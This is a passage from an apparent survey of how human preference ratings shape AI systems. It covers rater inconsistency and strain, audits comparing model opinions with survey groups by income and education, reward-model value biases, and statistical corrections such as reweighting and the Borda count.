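Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types and suggest a different response to each. They applied the scheme to 44 pairs of ratings in PRISM in which one person had scored an identical answer to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart:

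| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example of one person's scores | Suggested response | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | A routine greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement assembled on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
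| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, here not fully formed | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Train on it | 1 |

The single genuine preference does not mean that only 2% of all ratings are genuine, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected pairs whose scores disagreed, leaving out everyone who gave the same answer the same score twice. They also classified the pairs partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 pairs about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from that rule.

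Another difficulty is that some of the 44 pairs, which Ghafouri and colleagues treat as ratings of the same answer on different occasions, may be ratings of two identical answers shown together. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM participants rated two answers from the same model, and a model sometimes writes the same thing twice. One pair concerns a reply to a user who had said thank you for some investment advice, which she scored 100 and 50. She is unlikely to have had the same conversation twice, so she may well have seen the two copies together. Someone shown two identical replies, each with its own slider, may score them differently because the task seems to call for a comparison. We could learn little from such scores about whether her opinions are stable over time.

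When raters really have no opinion, their effect on the learned reward depends on how they answer. Suppose 70% of raters have a view and choose answer A 80% of the time, while the other 30% choose at random. A will win 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this into a reward gap of 0.90, compared with 1.39 for the raters with views alone. A system trained on these ratings would still learn that people prefer A, but would underestimate how strongly. But if the raters without a view tend to choose the longer answer or the first one on the screen, the system will learn a preference that nobody holds, and collecting more ratings will make it more confident in that preference.

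Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some inconsistency is informative. A rater who chooses A in 75% of contexts can reasonably count as having a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues object to treating her like someone who answers at random or someone whose choices depend on the wording, because a developer should handle the three cases differently.

### How common inconsistency is

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored. The scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) in PRISM and in 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) in PluriHarms. Both figures probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves.

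Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs involved identical answers. In the rest, the answers were similar but not the same, and a rater may have had a reason to prefer one. Ghafouri and colleagues also give a much higher rate for PRISM, 54.9%, in a check that found 43,933 pairs using the same similarity threshold. This check probably matched prompts without matching answers. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, most of which began with four models answering the same prompt. Four answers make six pairs, so these opening turns alone would produce up to about 48,000 pairs. The researchers had asked people to give different scores to different answers.

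The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, each scored by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the pairs asked for the same thing in different words. In the other four, one request was worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to an animal. A careful rater should give those two requests different scores, yet the 35.7% counts any large difference as an inconsistency. Their own breakdown separates the cases:

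| How the two scores compared | Pairs with the same meaning | Pairs where one request was worse |
|---|---|---|
| Within 15 points | 199 | 255 |
| 16 to 30 points apart | 35 | – |
| More than 30 points apart | 47 | – |
| More than 15 points apart, worse request scored higher | – | 106 |
| More than 15 points apart, worse request scored lower | – | 31 |

About 106 of the 240 differences were in the direction the researchers thought correct. Excluding these reduces the rate to about 20%. Ghafouri and colleagues describe 78 comparisons (11.6%) as strongly inconsistent. These are the 47 very large differences between requests with the same meaning and the 31 cases in which the rater scored the worse request lower.

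Even so, wording had a clear effect on some ratings. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average scores for these requests were 79.6 and 64.7, so combining everyone's ratings did not remove the difference. In another pair, about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but these inconsistencies cancelled out in the averages, which were 48.2 and 49.3.

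One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and others might disagree. For instance, one reactor request mentions ignoring alarms, and the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown. The first had the higher average, and it may sound more reckless. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey using variations they wrote themselves. Two of the 15 participants (about 13%) gave equivalent requests scores at least 15 points apart.

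Developers could measure inconsistency in their own data fairly cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5% to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. To distinguish people who have no opinion from people who construct a new one each time, developers would also need to vary the wording.

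### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

To see whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure from the one based on similar pairs. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided how much each person's scores varied within a theme by how much they varied within random sets of requests. A ratio well below 1 means that the person scores requests on the same theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means that the person's scores vary as much within a theme as in a random set.

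People with higher ratios judged content less harmful (r = −0.65). The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes ratings in one direction instead of averaging out.

However, the measure may partly create this result. Suppose a theme contains five requests of increasing seriousness. A strict rater scores them 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, while a lenient one scores them 10, 20, 40, 70 and 100. Both are consistent, since their scores never fall as the requests become more serious. But the strict rater's scores vary far less because she has reached the top of the scale. Dividing by each person's usual variation removes the problem only if her scores bunch up to the same extent in every theme, and a strict rater's scores probably bunch up most in the themes with the worst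 requests. The ratio can therefore make a careful, lenient person look inconsistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated what a developer with few raters per item would see. For each of the 150 requests, they repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line between harmless and harmful. They report that removing inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of the verdicts, but their detailed results show a lower figure. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters reversed 17 verdicts (11.3%), while drawing only from the less consistent half reversed 11. Together these make 28 reversals, or 18.7%, so the reported figure appears to combine the two.

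Some of those 17 verdicts might have changed whichever raters the researchers had removed, because most of the requests were borderline by design. A comparison with removing half the raters at random would show how much of the change comes from inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the system that a developer then trains.

They also tested whether rater traits predict the ratio, using 97 of the PluriHarms raters, and found that hardly any did. Each step up the income scale was associated with a change of 0.003 in the ratio, and each step up in education with a change of 0.008. Both estimates were smaller than their margins of error. Small effects are still possible, but these results give developers no grounds for excluding poorer or less educated people as unreliable.

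Inconsistency and demographic skew are therefore separate problems. Recruiting raters from every income group would still leave some who give the same request both 100 and 0. If a developer kept only the most consistent raters, the pool could still be made up of young graduates who all reliably prefer answers written for young graduates.

### Raters under strain

A rater's scores might also change with her state of mind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who rate answers under sustained stress may come to favour replies that comfort the user immediately and postpone practical advice. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but report no results.

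They argue that averaging would not remove such an effect. Suppose 20% of ratings come from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the more comforting answer by 15 percentage points. That answer's chance of winning then rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points. If it would otherwise have won half the time, it now wins 53%, and the Bradley-Terry reward gap becomes 0.12 instead of 0. More ratings collected under the same conditions would still give 53%.

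Raters who work together may also be influenced in the same way, so a large pool may be less informative than it looks. To estimate the effective number of raters, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey research that divides the actual number by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the team size and ρ measures how similar answers are within a team. In their example, 1,000 raters work in teams of 200 and ρ = 0.1, so the divisor is 20.9 and the pool is worth about 48 independent raters. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured ρ among people who rate AI answers.

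Most of the evidence that strain is common comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have described repeated exposure to violent material, high quotas, insecure contracts and little psychological support. Conditions may differ for people who compare ordinary answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that strain could carry over if the same workers do both jobs, or could arise directly when the conversations they rate are about abuse or suicide.

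They make five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for comforting answers grows as she sees more distressing material, but testing it requires records that only developers and vendors hold. The other four concern the style of trained systems. One, for example, is that the comforting style should be strongest in replies to people in distress and weak in replies to factual questions. That pattern could have several other causes, including a developer's deliberate choice.

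The planned pilot study cannot settle the question either. It would compare three training stages of one publicly available model on 200 prompts to check whether the measures of comforting language are reliable. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons in that model's training, so human strain could have affected those ratings only indirectly, through GPT-4o's own training.

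An experiment on raters would be more informative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing people's ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review. Carvalho and colleagues' payday method would avoid causing stress, since a vendor could randomly assign each rater to receive a batch shortly before or after payday. This method would also test whether a shortage of money affects ratings. The effect may be small, because people in the original study chose about as sensibly before payday as after it.

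### What raters are for

Whether a pool is unrepresentative depends on what its members are supposed to contribute. Coyne distinguishes three answers. On the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. On the evidence model, they tell the designers something they did not know, either about the facts or about what a community thinks. On the authority model, they make decisions on the public's behalf, and the designers should follow those decisions even when they disagree. Each has different implications for who should be in the pool:

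| Model | What a rater contributes | What is wrong with a bad pool |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' own judgement | Its members often disagree with the designers |
| Evidence about facts | Knowledge or relevant experience | It lacks expertise, or people placed to notice certain harms |
| Evidence about a community's views | A share in the community's opinion | Its make-up differs from the community's |
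| Authority | A decision on behalf of the public | Nobody chose it at random or to be representative |

On the extension model, OpenAI's 40 raters were a good pool, because the company was aligning the system to its researchers' preferences and had picked raters who agreed with them. Complaining that the raters were too young or too similar would make little sense. The objection that inferred values belong to one period and kind of economy still applies, but to the designers, whose values the raters were reproducing.

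Anthropic's 2022 project fits the evidence model better. Its researchers let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not remove people for disagreeing. They hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd, which Condorcet's jury theorem describes mathematically. If each rater is right 60% of the time and they err independently, the majority vote of 5 raters is right about 68% of the time, and that of 101 raters about 98%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because none of them has experienced the harm in question, the majority vote of a larger group is more likely to be wrong. Raters' errors might also not be independent if they worked in one office under the same pressures.

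Coyne therefore thinks that a diverse pool of raters matters more than a proportional one for gathering evidence about harm. If 2% of a population depends on high-interest loans, a proportional pool of 40 would probably include one such borrower or none. A developer who wanted to know whether advice about these loans was harmful would need to recruit several of these borrowers. If she wanted to know what the whole population thinks of the advice, she should keep the true proportions.

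The authority model is the most demanding. Coyne compares its raters to a small legislature, whose members have authority only because they are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers have agreed to be bound by their judgements. For a system with users all over the world, someone must also decide which public the raters represent. A random sample of paying subscribers, for example, would be wealthier than a random sample of everyone the system affects.

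Developers can also combine the models in ways that defeat their purpose. A company that wants to know what the public finds offensive, but drops raters who disagree with its own staff, will mostly measure its staff's opinions. Unclear instructions can have a similar effect. OpenAI asked its raters to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left open whether they should apply company policy, their own standards or other people's.

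Some of the disagreement between raters may arise because they understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could apply their own meaning consistently, so showing a rater the same item twice would not reveal the problem. If poorer raters tended to read "helpful" as practical and richer ones as informative, a developer could mistake this difference in interpretation for a difference in values.

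Coyne recommends using different models of the raters' role for different qualities. Designers may reasonably decide a system's tone themselves, with raters acting as an extension of their judgement. Other questions require evidence, about facts when judging whether a medicine's dose is correct and about a community's views when judging whether a song lyric is offensive. He would have raters with authority decide whether a system should take a position on a political controversy.

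The choice of model also determines whether a developer should remove inconsistent raters. On a question of fact, someone who gives the same dose two different ratings is a poor source, so it is sensible to leave her out. On the authority model, removing the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters would exclude half the people entitled to decide. Because that half gave lower harm scores, removing them would also make the system stricter than the full group wanted.

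## Audits of trained and deployed systems

A skew among raters affects users only if it persists through training, so researchers audit finished systems to check whether it does. They usually give a model questions from an opinion survey and compare its answers with those of different groups of people.

### OpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test built from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center polls. The paper compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long since superseded, with those of 60 groups of Americans.

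Since people in any group disagree, they recorded the probability a model gave to each option, not just its top answer. The score depends on how far that probability would have to move along the scale to match the group's answers. Suppose a question has four ordered options and a group splits evenly between the first two. If a model puts all its probability on the second option, half of it would have to move one step, and the largest possible move is three steps. The score is 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match.

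| Model | Income under $30,000 | Income $100,000 or more | Did not finish high school | Postgraduate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| j1-grande (AI21, base) | 0.825 | 0.794 | 0.827 | 0.788 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, tuned) | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.812 | 0.789 |
| davinci (OpenAI, base) | 0.801 | 0.777 | 0.801 | 0.775 |
| text-davinci-001 (OpenAI, tuned) | 0.716 | 0.710 | 0.714 | 0.712 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI, tuned) | 0.758 | 0.764 | 0.750 | 0.766 |
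| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, tuned) | 0.692 | 0.708 | 0.684 | 0.716 |

The base models, which had only learned to predict internet text, were closest to people with low incomes and little schooling. The last OpenAI model, tuned on human feedback, was closest to the rich and highly educated. Santurkar and colleagues noted that this was consistent with OpenAI's report that its raters were mostly young and college-educated. Every model matched people over 65 poorly, and OpenAI had employed almost no raters of that age.

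Not every tuned model shows the reversal. AI21's tuned model kept the pattern of its base model, and text-davinci-001 narrowly did too. The pattern first reverses in text-davinci-002, which Santurkar and colleagues describe as trained without reinforcement learning, on example answers that people wrote. That model was also built on a different base model from davinci, so the OpenAI rows don't show one system before and after feedback. Text-davinci-003 was further from every group than davinci was, with the score falling by 0.109 for the poorest group and 0.069 for the richest.

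Part of the fall came from overconfidence. On most questions text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option, while real groups are divided. This alone could reverse which of two groups a model scores higher with. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of one group choose the four options, and 70%, 20%, 10% and 0% of another. Both groups favour the first option. A model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.83 with the first group and 0.63 with the second. A model that puts all its probability on the first option scores 0.67 with the first group and 0.87 with the second.

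If poorer people's answers are more spread out, a model can seem to move from matching the poor to matching the rich just because its answers become concentrated on fewer options. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that models often appeared closest to whichever group's answers were most evenly spread. This spread probably isn't the whole explanation, because on contentious topics text-davinci-003 matched the most common views of liberals and moderates in particular. But small differences between groups are unreliable when the score mixes what a group thinks with how much its members disagree.

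### Current models and European survey answers

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) audited ten current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 47 questions on values and opinions from the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 30 countries in 2023 and 2024. They asked each model each question 20 times, took the most frequent answer, and dropped eight questions that at least one model refused to answer.

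Their score measures the distance between the model's answer and each person's, divided by the number of options and subtracted from 1. Average scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745 depending on the model. The differences between groups of people were much smaller:

| Groups compared (closer to the models first) | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
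| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

On a question with six options, the gap by household income is a bit less than a quarter of one step. That is small for any single question, but almost every measure of social position shows a gap in the same direction. People with more education, higher incomes, white-collar jobs or no money troubles in childhood gave answers closer to the models'.

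Some of the gap may be due to country, because people who struggle on their income are more common in poorer countries such as Bulgaria. Wightman and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the survey's record of which tenth of their own country's income range people fall in, which removes much of this problem. They also tested whether countries differ only because some have more graduates or fewer religious people. When they reweighted each country to have the same mix of people, the differences between countries hardly shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

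The choice of questions made more difference. With the full set, country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in people's scores, depending on the model. When Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 questions based on Schwartz's theory of basic values, country explained much less for the GPT and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium. The full set includes opinions on matters such as same-sex couples, where models mostly refused or answered in favour of equal rights. A Bulgarian and a Swede may therefore hold similar basic values and still differ in how closely a model matches their views on policy, so the survey does not show that the whole gap is a difference in values.

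Because this score compares the model's answer with each person's and averages the results, a divided group gets a low average whatever the model answers. Wightman and colleagues checked for a tendency to give extreme answers and concluded that it did not explain their main results. Use of the scale could matter more for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which often chose the middle. They had the two highest overall scores, perhaps because a middle answer is never very far from anyone's.

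### Reward models

The audits described so far tested models that produce text. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models, mostly in 2024. Reward models are one step closer to the ratings. Elle gave each one a survey question paired with each possible answer, then converted the rewards into probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula extended to more than two options.

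On the OpinionQA questions, the reward models were closest to people from the American South and people with little formal education, and were also relatively close to people earning under $30,000. This is the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found for text-davinci-003 and of the pattern in Europe. The order of the income groups was similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement), but the order of the education groups varied much more (0.42).

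There isn't enough evidence to conclude that reward models favour the poor. If the rewards for the options were close together, the resulting probabilities would be nearly even, which would best match whichever group is most divided. Reward models are also trained to score full replies to requests, so a bare survey option is an unfamiliar input. They also start out as language models, so they may have kept the leaning towards the views of low-income people that Santurkar and colleagues found in base models.

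There is good evidence that reward models keep some value biases from the pretrained models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had used the same preference data to train two reward models, one from Gemma and one from Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

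Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and models built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. This pattern held across 54 versions of the question. The difference was medium-sized (about 0.4 when standardised) and was already present in the two base models, before any tuning.

Christian and colleagues then trained small reward models, changing only the base model. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two bases narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even that was not enough with a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen. So two developers could collect the same ratings from the same raters and still reward different answers. The study measured words about achievement and relationships, but did not test whether the inherited leanings follow income or class.

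### Whether survey tests are stable

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that the results of survey tests of cultural alignment often reflect the format of the test. They gave five leading models of the time 180 questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

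Khan and colleagues' clearest example is an earlier finding that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality. The original researchers had made the model choose between saving people in one country and people in another. Khan and colleagues reproduced a ranking of countries using a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added one, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The forced choices are therefore weak evidence of a settled ranking, though they might still matter if a system had to decide without a neutral option.

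They also found that a few cultural dimensions are poor predictors of the rest. When they grouped countries by only one or two of the six dimensions in a standard framework, the groups matched those based on all six hardly better than chance, for people as well as models. Similarly, Santurkar and colleagues had found that even the models that leaned liberal overall gave conservative answers about religion.

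Khan and colleagues also could not reliably get a model to answer as someone from a given country would. With a standard prompt, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from each other. With an optimised prompt, they were about twice as far. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports a related failure, in which models' descriptions of all countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale.

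Khan and colleagues do not think that such tests are fundamentally invalid. The most robust finding is the order of groups within one survey. When Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options and changed the instructions, the scores changed a little, but the same groups stayed near the top. The European results are less secure in this respect. Asking a question 20 times in one format measures how much a model's answers vary by chance, but not how they would change with a different format. All ten models also saw the same scales, so if they all leaned towards one end, people who answered at that end would look well represented by all ten.

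Tests without survey questions avoid some of these problems. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit and YouTube text from communities of different socioeconomic status. Models adjusted their style only slightly to each community, and they imitated higher-status groups better. This agrees with the European audit, although it concerns how people write, not what they value.

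*'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on 30,000 invented college applicants. The models favoured applicants from poorer backgrounds, even among those with equal academic records, and favoured them more when they had to explain their decisions. This need not contradict the surveys. Many well-off graduates think colleges should make allowances for a hard start in life, so a model that shared their opinions might well favour poorer applicants.

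### AI judges

Smart and colleagues found AI judges so often in alignment papers that they added a question to their scoring sheet about whether the researchers had consulted any humans. They worry that using AI judges will leave people fewer ways to contest the values in AI systems, but they did not test whether it changes whose values the systems reflect.

Elle's audit allows a rough comparison of human and AI judges, because the reward models' training preferences came from different sources. Starling's came from rankings by GPT-4 and UltraRM's partly from GPT-4's ratings, while Beaver's came from human comparisons. The order of the income groups was nevertheless almost the same for all seven models. AI judges may have reproduced the human pattern, but the base models or the scoring method could also explain the agreement.

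Christian and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of judge could change the skew, because a judge inherits leanings from its base model. If the judge is one of the models in the European audit, its stated opinions are somewhat closer to those of educated and financially comfortable people. Those opinions might not affect how it compares two recipes, but they might affect how it compares answers about welfare or religion. If they do, the lean would not average out, because the same judge makes every comparison.

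A direct test would give the same pairs of answers to an AI judge and to raters from several income groups, then train a separate system on each set of choices. That would show whether the choices differ and whether the difference affects the answers users get.

### Engagement and stated preference on Twitter

Systems that rank posts or videos infer what people want from clicks, likes and replies. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how well this worked on Twitter. In February 2023 they collected the tweets that its algorithm had chosen for about 800 American users, along with the tweets each user would have seen in a feed that showed the newest first. They then asked each user about the tweets from both feeds, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like them.

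Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users said that the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer those tweets to the chronological ones. Across all tweets, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement had some value as a signal of what people wanted. It failed mainly where people react strongly to things they would rather not see.

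Both measures come from the same people at the same time, so differences in income or culture between users cannot explain why their behaviour and their answers diverged. The answers are also an imperfect standard, since someone may enjoy a political fight more than she admits. When Milli and colleagues ranked the tweets by stated preference, anger and hostility fell, but users also saw fewer tweets from people they disagreed with.

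Twitter also had a commercial reason to keep people engaged, so its ranking was never simply an attempt to find out what users valued. A company with this incentive could know that users dislike a kind of post and still show it.

### Health spending as a measure of need

A well-documented error from treating behaviour as a sign of something else comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to find the patients with the greatest medical need and give them extra help, such as more attention from nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm scored patients by how much it predicted their care would cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared these scores with patients' medical records at a large hospital.

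At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the score where the programme enrolled people automatically, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those enrolled automatically, instead of 17.7%.

The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The error came from using cost as a measure of need. The health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poverty makes it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, even for people with insurance, and doctors may treat Black patients differently. The algorithm treated the lack of a specialist's bill as a sign of good health, even when the patient had been unable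 to reach a specialist. Similarly, the noodle eater's dinners revealed nothing about her tastes on nights when she could not afford a restaurant.

This case concerns patients' need for treatment rather than their values, and a patient can need treatment that she doesn't want. The mechanism still applies to value learning, because unequal access lowered the recorded figure for one group even though what it was meant to measure was no lower in that group.

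This audit was conclusive because the researchers had blood tests and diagnoses, which measured health separately from spending. Working with the algorithm's manufacturer, they tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut the disparity by 84%. Someone auditing a system for values has no such separate measure. They can compare the system's answers with people's survey answers, but the proofs about choices apply to survey answers too.

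### Where a skew comes from

Even a reliable audit of a language model measures only the combined effect of everything that shaped the model. Its pretraining text, the raters, the instructions they followed and the developer's own rules can all shift its answers in the same direction. Santurkar and colleagues warned against inferring the make-up of OpenAI's rater pool from their results, because the company had not disclosed the data or raters behind its commercial models.

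The mathematics of training makes the contributions hard to separate. Christian and colleagues give the standard result for a model tuned on rewards with a penalty for drifting from its base. For two answers it amounts to

odds after tuning = odds before tuning × exp(k × reward gap)

where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose raters choose answer A over answer B 73% of the time, which is a reward gap of 1. If the base model gave both answers equal odds and k is 1, the tuned model will give A 73% of the time, exactly as the raters did. If the base model gave A only 20% of the time, the tuned model will give it 40% of the time, although most raters preferred it. An auditor who saw the 40% could easily conclude that the raters had preferred B.

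With equal starting odds and k = 5, however, the tuned model will give A more than 99% of the time. Strong tuning can thus turn a moderate majority into near-unanimity, which may explain why text-davinci-003's answers to opinion questions vary so little. Base models also influence the results through the reward models built on them.

The effects of raters and written rules are just as hard to tell apart, especially when a developer has picked raters who agree with its staff, as Coyne reports that OpenAI did. For instance, a current model's answer in favour of equal rights for same-sex couples may come from a written policy, the views of educated raters or the views of the people who wrote most of its training text. All three would put the model's answers closer to those of a graduate in Stockholm than to those of a pensioner in rural Bulgaria.

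To separate the effects of the base model, raters, prompts and instructions, someone has to retrain the system with only one of them changed. Christian and colleagues did this for the base model. An equivalent experiment for raters would keep everything else the same and collect ratings from a richer pool of raters and a poorer one. Outside researchers could run that experiment on a small open model, but only the developers of commercial systems have the data to run it on those systems.

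## Tests of statistical corrections to choice and rating data

A developer who finds that her raters were mostly well-off could adjust the ratings she already has, which is cheaper than hiring new raters. She might give some people's answers more weight, look for disagreement that her data don't explain, or fit separate reward models to different people. With purchase data, she might adjust what people would pay to account for their incomes. Researchers have tested most of these corrections, though usually on simulated people.

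### Reweighting raters

Pollsters routinely give extra weight to people from groups that their sample under-represents, and a developer can do the same with raters. Suppose 70% of her raters have high incomes, and 60% of them prefer answer A to answer B. The other 30% have low incomes, and 30% of them prefer A. Overall, 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 51% of raters prefer A. But if only 40% of the system's users have high incomes, she can multiply each high-income rating by 40/70 and each low-income rating by 60/30. A's share then falls to 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 42%, so B wins.

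Reweighting makes the result less precise, because each low-income rating, along with its chance error, now counts 3.5 times as much as a high-income one. By a standard formula from survey research, 1,000 raters weighted this way give about as much precision as 700 unweighted ones. Reweighting also assumes that the low-income people in the pool resemble those outside it, which is doubtful if the developer recruited them online.

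Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, came close to testing reweighting. They used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different tastes, mixed the groups in different proportions, and trained a standard reward model on each mixture. They then measured how often the model correctly predicted each group's choices:

| Ratio of group 1 to group 2 | Accuracy for group 1 | Accuracy for group 2 |
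|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A 2:1 majority was enough to make the model no better for the smaller group than guessing, which would be right half the time. Balancing a 10:1 pool raised accuracy for the smaller group by 28 points and lowered it for the larger group by 5. However, the researchers changed the number of raters, not their weights. Reweighting a 10:1 pool would have to achieve the same result with far fewer people from the smaller group.

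A developer who tested the models on the same skewed pool might not notice the problem. Averaged over a 10:1 mix of people, the model trained on the 10:1 pool is right 68.9% of the time, and the model trained on a balanced pool is right 67.1% of the time. She would therefore choose the model that fails the smaller group.

Reweighting gives underrepresented raters their fair share of influence, but it doesn't correct for the circumstances that shaped their answers. Suppose raters compare two answers to a question about a toothache. Answer A recommends a dentist, and answer B explains how to manage the pain at home. Low-income raters may prefer B because they can't afford a dentist, although they care about their teeth as much as anyone. Giving their ratings more weight makes the system recommend home remedies more often, including to people who could afford treatment.

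### Hidden context and the Borda count

A developer can reweight raters by income only if she knows their incomes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what standard methods do when she doesn't know them. They use "hidden context" to mean any fact that affects a rating but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well-off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This slightly improves the service for most students but seriously harms those who need the grant to afford college.

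For example, suppose 80% of students have high incomes and each lose 1 unit of benefit by reading about the grant, while the 20% with low incomes each gain 20 units. The average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, which favours including the information. But 80% of students choose the answer without it, so the Bradley-Terry formula scores that answer 1.39 higher. If the low-income students gained only 2 units each, the average would be −0.4 and leaving the information out would be right, yet every student would make the same choice as before. Comparisons show which answer each person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always rank answers by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

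They also prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. If every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, an answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. Suppose a tenant in a dispute with her landlord could hire a solicitor, go to a free advice centre or write a letter herself. Of the raters, 60% are well-off and rank the options in that order. The other 40% are poorer and rank the advice centre first, the letter second and the solicitor last:

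| Answer | Preferred to solicitor | Preferred to advice centre | Preferred to letter | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solicitor | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Advice centre | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Letter | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer the solicitor to each of the alternatives, but the reward model will score the advice centre highest. That seems a reasonable compromise here, since the advice centre is everyone's first or second choice. However, if the developer had left out the letter, the solicitor would have won by 60% to 40%, even though nobody's opinion of solicitors or advice centres would have changed.

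The well-off raters could also get their way by lying. If they claimed to prefer the letter to the advice centre, the centre's count would fall to 40% and the solicitor would come top. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

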